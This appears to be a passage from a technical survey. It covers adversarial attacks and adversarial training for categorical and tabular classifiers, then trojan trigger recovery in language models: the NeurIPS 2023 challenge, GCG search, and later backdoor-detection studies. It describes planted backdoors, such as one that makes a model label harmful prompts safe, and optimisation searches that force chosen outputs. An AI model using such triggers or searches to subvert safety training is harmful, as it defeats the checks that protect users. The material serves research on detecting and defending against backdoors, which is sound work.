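The extra evaluations help the variant select better features, because they measure the effect of replacing a feature instead of masking it. The variant also doesn't need a neutral reference value, which a gene sequence may not have.

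### Success rates and running times

Xu and colleagues attacked an LSTM on the security logs, which come from an intrusion prevention system, and on the gene data set, Splice. They attacked a character-based CNN on AG's News. Each cell gives the success rate and the average time, apparently per input.

| Data | Changes | Search Attack | "Greedy Attack" | Gradient-guided greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
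| Logs | 1 | 66.1%, 39 s | 66.1%, 35 s | 41.5%, 2.1 s | 67.6%, 14 s |
| Logs | 2 | 81.2%, 2,028 s | 71.3%, 38 s | 63.7%, 2.0 s | 80.5%, 14 s |
| Logs | 5 | over 10 hours | 91.2%, 43 s | 82.4%, 4.6 s | 96.6%, 15 s |
| News | 1 | 41.2%, 15 s | 41.2%, 15 s | 32.4%, 0.4 s | 46.3%, 16 s |
| News | 4 | 83.1%, 19,160 s | 74.5%, 16 s | 67.5%, 0.6 s | 84.7%, 18 s |
| News | 5 | over 10 hours | 86.6%, 16 s | 72.3%, 0.9 s | 90.2%, 17 s |
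| Genes | 1 | 72.1%, 0.9 s | 72.1%, 0.9 s | 61.7%, 0.03 s | 72.1%, 3.3 s |
| Genes | 5 | 92.6%, 8.3 s | 83.7%, 0.9 s | 80.5%, 0.04 s | 92.9%, 3.0 s |

With two to five changes, PCAA's success rate was 4 to 10 points higher than the greedy variant's. Its best result was on the logs, where with two changes it came within a point of Search Attack and took 14 seconds instead of 34 minutes.

PCAA was faster than the greedy variant only on the logs. On the gene data it took about three times as long, because the constant C outweighs a search of only 305 evaluations. In the 3.3 seconds PCAA took, the greedy variant could have made about 1,100 evaluations. The same calculation gives about 9,000 for the logs and 20,000 for the news items.

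Algorithm 1 would probably have been faster than PCAA on every dataset, though its success rate is unknown. It chooses values in the same way as the gradient-guided greedy attack, but replaces the gradient with only d masked evaluations. Making five changes would probably take about 5 seconds on the logs, 1 second on the news items and 0.2 seconds on the genes.

With a single change allowed, PCAA's success rate was higher than that of Search Attack and the greedy variant, by 1.5 points on the logs and 5 points on the news items. This is odd because both searches try every possible single change, so no attack should do better. One possible reason is that they keep only the change with the highest loss. With three or more classes, that change may leave the prediction correct while another with a lower loss would have caused an error. PCAA succeeds if any of its draws causes an error. If this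 explains the gap, it also explains part of PCAA's lead with larger budgets.

The comparison also omits greedy search with rescoring, which beat a single ranking in every setting Yoo and colleagues tested. *AdvCat* (2022) describes one such attack, FSGS, for categorical data. At the speeds above, rescoring every value for five changes would take about 4.5 seconds on a gene fragment but nearly three minutes on a log entry. Relaxation is therefore most attractive when features have many possible values.

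Even then, a better mixture doesn't guarantee a better real input. *MUGEN* (2026), a method for altering graph data so that models cannot learn from it, therefore avoids relaxation for categorical features. It uses the gradient only to rank possible changes, as *HotFlip* does, and then evaluates the top-ranked ones exactly. Mixtures may have been less of a problem for PCAA, because one value dominates each row of the fitted tables that Xu and colleagues plot for the logs.

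### Training against the attack

Adversarial training solves the same min-max problem for text and tables as for malware, using an attack to approximate the inner maximum. The classifier's weights keep changing, so old attacks become outdated and the defender has to attack the training data repeatedly. The greedy variant takes 15.7 seconds to make four changes to a text, so attacking each of the 120,000 training texts in AG's News once would take 22 days.

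PCAA would take even longer at the speed in the table. It becomes practical because its gradient steps are the same for every input, so a graphics card can process a batch at once, and because the defender trains with a single ζ. Greedy search can also run its candidates in batches, although the reported times suggest that Xu and colleagues tried them one by one. Search can be fast enough when a dataset has few features. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) uses random and greedy search to generate its attacks.

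In Xu and colleagues' method, PAdvT, the defender fits a table to each input in a batch, draws examples from the tables, and updates the classifier to lower its loss on those examples. The defender then raises λ if the average change to the inputs was more than ζ, and lowers λ if it was less.

These are the error rates for the news classifier.

| Training | Unaltered texts | Search Attack | "Greedy Attack" | *HotFlip* | PCAA |
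|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.7% | 83.1% | 74.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| On *HotFlip* attacks | 14.0% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| On PCAA attacks | 14.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% | 45.4% | 49.5% |

The classifier trained on PCAA resisted the other attacks about as well as it resisted PCAA, so the defence was not specific to one method's output. But Search Attack still fooled it on half the texts. The attack probably changed only four characters per text, since the ordinary classifier's error rates under the search attacks match those for a budget of four. Training on PCAA also raised the error rate on unaltered texts by 6 points.

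On IMDB reviews, Xu and colleagues let the attacker replace words only with listed synonyms. PAdvT cut an LSTM's error rate under Search Attack from 94.9% to 37.3%, but raised its error rate on unaltered reviews from 15.5% to 18.6%. ASCC, an earlier defence that trains on mixtures of synonyms' embeddings, did slightly better, with error rates of 34.7% under attack and 17.8% on unaltered reviews. But PAdvT does not need similar values to have similar embeddings, so it also suits data other than text.

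The LSTM trained on *HotFlip* attacks had an error rate of 50.6% under a genetic algorithm but 75.2% under Search Attack. Testing it only with the genetic algorithm would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

The synonym lists were also imperfect. The list for "good" includes "bad", and one printed example of a successful attack changes "The film looks great" to "The film expects great".

### Putting a price on each change

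Counting changes makes sense for a gene sequence, where each mutation is a separate event. In fraud detection, one change may be free and another impossible. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, therefore limit the attacker's spending:

c(x, x′) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

The cost cᵢ comes from a table of prices for changing feature i from any value to any other. In one data set, changing the device type costs $0.10, an email address at one provider costs $0.12, and an address at another costs $50. An attacker with $10 can afford the first two changes together but not the third. Prices can depend on the direction of the change. In another data set, moving from a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10, and the reverse costs $10.

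Kireev and colleagues already had a search over real inputs that accounts for such prices, but it takes 1 to 10 seconds per example. Running it on 100,000 examples in each of the 400 passes they used on one data set would take between 15 months and nearly 13 years.

They instead train with a relaxation called Cat-PGD, which takes gradient steps on mixtures of values, without Gumbel noise, and projects the result back to a valid mixture within the budget. A partial change costs a proportional share of the full price, so $10 pays for a mixture with 20% of its weight on the $50 address. The model is therefore trained against some changes that no real attacker could afford.

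To test the defence, they went back to the search over real inputs. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on unaltered data and under attack. All three data sets have equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data and budget | Network, ordinary | Network, Cat-PGD | Random forest, ordinary | Random forest, robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
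| Online payments, $10 | 79.0% → 40.1% | 74.9% → 72.6% | 83.6% → 48.0% | 81.0% → 81.0% |
| Bank account applications, $1 | 75.5% → 48.3% | 70.9% → 70.4% | 72.3% → 42.8% | 65.8% → 65.8% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 83.1% → 70.6% | 72.8% → 72.6% | 78.0% → 55.2% | 73.4% → 66.7% |

Training with the relaxation protected the network against greedy search in all three cases. But on the card purchases, the network lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered data and gained only 2 under attack.

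A random forest is a large set of decision trees, which have no gradients to train with. Kireev and colleagues give it embeddings from the first layer of a neural network trained so that changes an attacker can afford do little damage. A tree can still separate two embeddings however close they are, so they also merge embeddings that lie close together. If two email providers end up with the same embedding, the trees treat them identically, and switching between them doesn't help the attacker.

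In a test on the bank data with another tree-based model, accuracy under attack was 48.3% without merging and 70.9% with the best merging threshold. Kireev and colleagues did not examine what happens if the assumed prices are wrong.

### Attacks that miss the categories

Many standard attacks barely test a model's categorical features. In *TabAttackBench* (2025), most attacks changed 0–1% of these features and 72–99% of the numerical ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) was the exception and changed about half of the categorical features. Other attacks produce impossible values. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports values as high as 247,739 in a one-hot feature, where only 0 and 1 are valid. Adding a step that enforces valid values took little extra time.

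Features can also constrain each other. For example, a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, developed CAPGD, a gradient attack that penalises broken rules and repairs some of them after each step. It worked well on phishing and loan data but had no effect on five classifiers of network traffic, whose data had 360 such rules.

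Those classifiers were not robust. When Simonetto and colleagues combined CAPGD with a genetic search, accuracy fell by up to 96.1 points more than under CAPGD alone, and only the traffic classifiers were still accurate enough under CAPGD for a drop that large. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) later used the combined attack to test more than 200 models trained with various defences.

A defence can also appear to work because the model has learned to recognise the attack. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained loan classifiers on several attacks and tested each classifier on every attack. The table shows a neural network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction, and random corruption sets numbers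 to their extremes or swaps categories.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| On PGD | 0.895 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| On random corruption | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| On a mixture of attacks | 0.899 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

After training on PGD, the network scored higher under that attack than on unaltered applications. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifts the attacked features in a way the network learns to recognise. The attack alters only applications that end in default, so the shift marks an applicant as a defaulter. The network caught 71% of defaulters who did not alter their applications and 89% of those who used PGD, so an applicant would do better not to attack.

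Training on PGD gave no protection against random corruption. In Xu and colleagues' tests, robustness carried over between attacks that searched the same set of permitted changes in different ways. Here, however, the gradient attacks mostly adjust numbers such as income, while random corruption also swaps categories such as loan purpose.

*Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) also concludes that training data must resemble the attack used in the test. The winners report that they had no samples of that attack, so they built an approximation from the organisers' description and trained on its output.

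## Searching for hidden triggers in language models

The searches used to attack classifiers can also help inspect a model for hidden behaviour. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the organisers planted phrases in language models. Each phrase triggered a fixed output, and entrants had to recover the phrases.

### The task

The organisers trained 1,000 trojans into each model. Each trojan pairs a trigger string with a target string that the model outputs when given the trigger. One trigger was "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", and its target was a Linux command. There were 100 targets, each with ten triggers. Entrants knew all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

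For a target t₁, …, t_m, an entrant looks for tokens a = (a₁, …, aₙ) that minimise

L(a) = −Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | a, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives each next token. This is the same discrete search as in the attacks on text, with the probability of a string in place of the probability of a wrong class. There is no original text to preserve, so the search needs no budget k and no check on meaning. It also has far more room. Pythia, the language model used in the challenge, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ phrases of ten tokens.

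According to the organisers' page on CodaLab, the platform that hosted the leaderboards, entrants submitted 20 phrases per target, each 5 to 50 tokens long. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, a report by entrants, explain the two main scores:

- Recall compares each planted trigger with the most similar of the 20 submitted phrases.
- The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compares the model's output after each submitted phrase with the target.

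Both scores use BLEU, which measures how many single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences two texts share. "Investing a chunk of my savings fully into gold" would score about 0.46 against the trigger above. Despite its name, REASR is therefore an average similarity, and a half-correct output earns partial credit. The average of the two scores decided the ranking.

### The two families of search

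One baseline was GBDA, the Gumbel-softmax attack on transformers, which here fits its table of token probabilities to a target string instead of an input text.

A second baseline, PEZ, also uses gradient steps but avoids mixtures of tokens. For each position, it stores a point in embedding space that need not match any token, and gives the model the nearest real token. It then computes the gradient at that token and applies it to the stored point. Small steps therefore add up, even when each is too small to change the nearest token. The weakness is that the gradient at the token may not be accurate for the stored point.

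Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) only ever works with real tokens. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every position in the current phrase.
2. Use the first-order estimate from *HotFlip* to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position.
3. Draw a random sample of these swaps and run the model on each one.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

A phrase of 20 tokens has about a million possible single-token swaps. With 256 replacements per position, the shortlist has 5,120, and a sample of 512 covers a tenth of those. The estimate only has to be good enough to put some useful swaps on the shortlist, because the final choice is based on the model's actual loss.

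| | Greedy Attack | GCG | Gumbel Attack | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing positions | masks each word once | keeps every position open | trained network | one table row per position |
| Choosing tokens | tests every candidate | shortlists by gradient, tests a sample | trained network | adjusts probabilities by gradient |
| Revising earlier choices | no | yes | only during training | yes, while fitting the table |
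| Model input during the search | real text | real text | mixtures | mixtures |
| Access needed | output probabilities | gradients | gradients for training | gradients |

GCG recomputes the gradient after every swap and can return to a position, so it can correct some of the mistakes that Greedy Attack makes when words interact. Like other greedy searches, it can still miss pairs of swaps that work only together. Gumbel Attack's speed would have helped little in the challenge, because the computation needed for training would have been spread over only 80 targets.

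### How the methods scored

Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller of the two models, which has 1.4 billion weights.

| Method | How it searches | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Gumbel-softmax mixtures | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | gradient steps with snapping | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| UAT | *HotFlip*'s estimate with beam search | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | averaged estimates, then exact tests | 0.077 | 0.358 |
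| GCG, public code | shortlist and test | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | shortlist and test | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The table doesn't show that greedy search beats relaxation, because the public GCG code did barely better than GBDA. The two versions of GCG differ far more from each other than the public version does from the relaxations. GBDA might also have improved with as much tuning as the winners gave GCG.

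Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), who won this track, write in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that baseline scores were low partly because the organisers had trained the models to resist standard methods such as PEZ and GCG. The winners' tuning cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17 on one A100 graphics card. Finding 1,600 phrases, 20 for each of 80 targets, would take under 8 hours with this tuning and 53 hours without it, and the rules allowed two days on such a card.

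Straznickas and colleagues also changed the loss to give the most weight to the least likely target token. The model always writes its most likely token, so one wrong token can spoil the rest of the output. Suppose that after one phrase, each of ten target tokens has a probability of 60%. The model will write all ten, because a token with a probability above 50% is always the most likely. Suppose that after another phrase, nine of the tokens have a probability of 99% and one has 5%. The model will probably write something else in place of the 5% token. The usual loss is 5.1 for the first phrase and 3.1 for the second, so minimising it would select the second phrase.

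The winners also found that a search often went much faster if it began from a known trigger for an unrelated target, sometimes needing only one to three rounds. They suspect that training had linked the trojans inside the model, but they did not establish how. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri describes a related effect, in which the model sometimes wrote one target while he was searching for another. His first working version of GCG scored about 20 out of 100. Starting from known triggers raised the score to about 30, and repeated runs with a growing pool of successful phrases eventually raised it to 56.

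### Some trigger or the planted one

By then, nearly all of Suri's phrases produced their targets, but his recall was only about 13%, which further work raised to 16%. The winners had the same problem. They measured a 100% success rate on their own system, but reported that no entrant identified the planted triggers.

Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some words with the planted triggers by chance. The winning recall of 0.167 falls within that range, so it is not evidence that the method recovered the triggers. All the other methods in the table scored below the range, probably because their phrases look less like ordinary sentences.

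Finding some phrase that produces a given target is easier than finding a planted one because so many phrases can work. If only one ten-token phrase in 10³⁰ produced the target, there would still be about 10¹⁷ of them, and at most ten would be planted. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, also attributes the gap to the size of this space, and suggests, but does not test, that the gap grows with model size.

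Even an exhaustive search for the lowest loss would usually return the wrong phrase, because the planted triggers often don't have the lowest loss. Straznickas and colleagues started GCG at the planted triggers and found that it stayed there for only about 33% of them. From the others, it moved to phrases that produced the target with higher probability. Fifty rounds typically cut the loss by 30%. In the model for the practice phase, GCG stayed at only 5.5% of the triggers, and the loss fell by 70%. Maloyan and colleagues tried other objectives, but none distinguished the planted triggers from other phrases.

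Someone inspecting a real model would know less than the entrants did. They might not have the list of targets, any known triggers or a copy of the model from before the tampering. But they may only need to know whether someone has tampered with the model, which Straznickas and colleagues expect to be much easier than finding the exact phrase.

### What mixtures lose and what testing costs

Mixtures of tokens that reach a low loss may stop working when real tokens replace them. This risk is greater when the goal is an exact string than when it is a wrong class, because an attack on a classifier can leave a safety margin, while an exact string needs every token to be correct. If each token of a 12-token target independently has a 90% chance of staying correct after the replacement, the whole target stays correct only about 28% of the time.

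GCG avoids this loss because it measures every swap on real tokens, but it needs many more model evaluations than GBDA. At 512 tests per round, 100 rounds of GCG take 51,200 evaluations for one phrase, while fitting a GBDA table takes about 1,000.

A fair comparison therefore gives each method equal computation. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods this way on four language models with 8 to 26 billion weights. Refined versions of GCG ranked highest. GBDA, PEZ and methods based on beam search did worse, although some of the beam-search methods stopped after using less than a tenth of their allowed computation. *HotFlip* came last by a wide margin. It relies on the same kind of estimate as GCG, so much of GCG's advantage over it probably comes from testing several swaps before choosing one.

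One method in the comparison builds its shortlist from random numbers instead of a gradient. Its average rank was about 5, close to standard GCG's 4.5. The same method with a real gradient averaged about 3, so gradients help, but exact tests can achieve a lot without them.

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on models that turn texts into embeddings for search engines, and the ranking was nearly the same. Researchers have also used the same searches against language models' safety training.

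These results don't rule out all relaxation methods, since two newer ones nearly matched GCG in the *Claudini* comparison. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax on the grounds that greedy replacement misses dependencies between tokens.

Real tokens can still cause trouble if the model splits the finished text differently, as sometimes happened with GBDA. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) deals with this in a search for facts that someone has overwritten in a language model. It uses GCG to find one prefix that makes the model prefer the original facts to the edited ones. The search accepts only sequences that satisfy

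tok(dec(a)) = a

where dec turns tokens into text and tok splits the text again. A person can then type the prefix into an ordinary text box, and the model will receive the tokens that the search tested.

### Trigger recovery since the challenge

Later studies have mostly confirmed that optimisation finds the wrong phrases. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reviews several methods for reconstructing triggers, reports that none had been shown to recover the real ones, and claims to do so itself. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested GBDA on language models trained to classify film reviews and Yahoo! questions. In most settings GBDA never recovered the planted trigger, and in its best setting it did so in 5 of 30 runs.

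*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, planted backdoors, another name for trojans, in about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors changed a general behaviour instead of producing a fixed string. For example, a trigger could make a model label harmful prompts as safe. The inspector knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. GCG and two other gradient-based methods never recovered a planted trigger, but they found phrases that produced the behaviour in other ways.

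Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried each candidate on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and was in the top three in 17.

This test is easier than a real inspection because the candidate pool is guaranteed to include the trigger. The advantage is modest for a one-token trigger, since an inspector could try the whole vocabulary. It would be larger for a two-token trigger, because trying every pair of the same 24,000 tokens would take about 86 billion model outputs, compared with 3.6 million for this test.

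A high success rate also doesn't prove that someone planted the token. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the planted trigger's top ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues could remove most false alarms with a second measurement, which uses gradients to see how a candidate changes the link between the input and the weights behind the behaviour.

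Sometimes a backdoor has no single trigger phrase to recover. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" set it off up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted triggers activated the tested backdoors. In such cases, a search that returns a phrase other than the planted one may still have found what the model learned.

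Other methods look for traces of the training instead of searching for a phrase that works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks tokens using the weights of a 360-million-parameter model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for four to six of the six two-word triggers, depending on the reference used for comparison. When the trigger was "Zenith protocol", for example, the top-ranked token was "protocol". An inspector could then search for the rest of the phrase.

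A scanner from Microsoft instead has the model write freely, since it may repeat training examples that contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean ones. It may work less well when the trigger is a style of writing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the free-writing step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.
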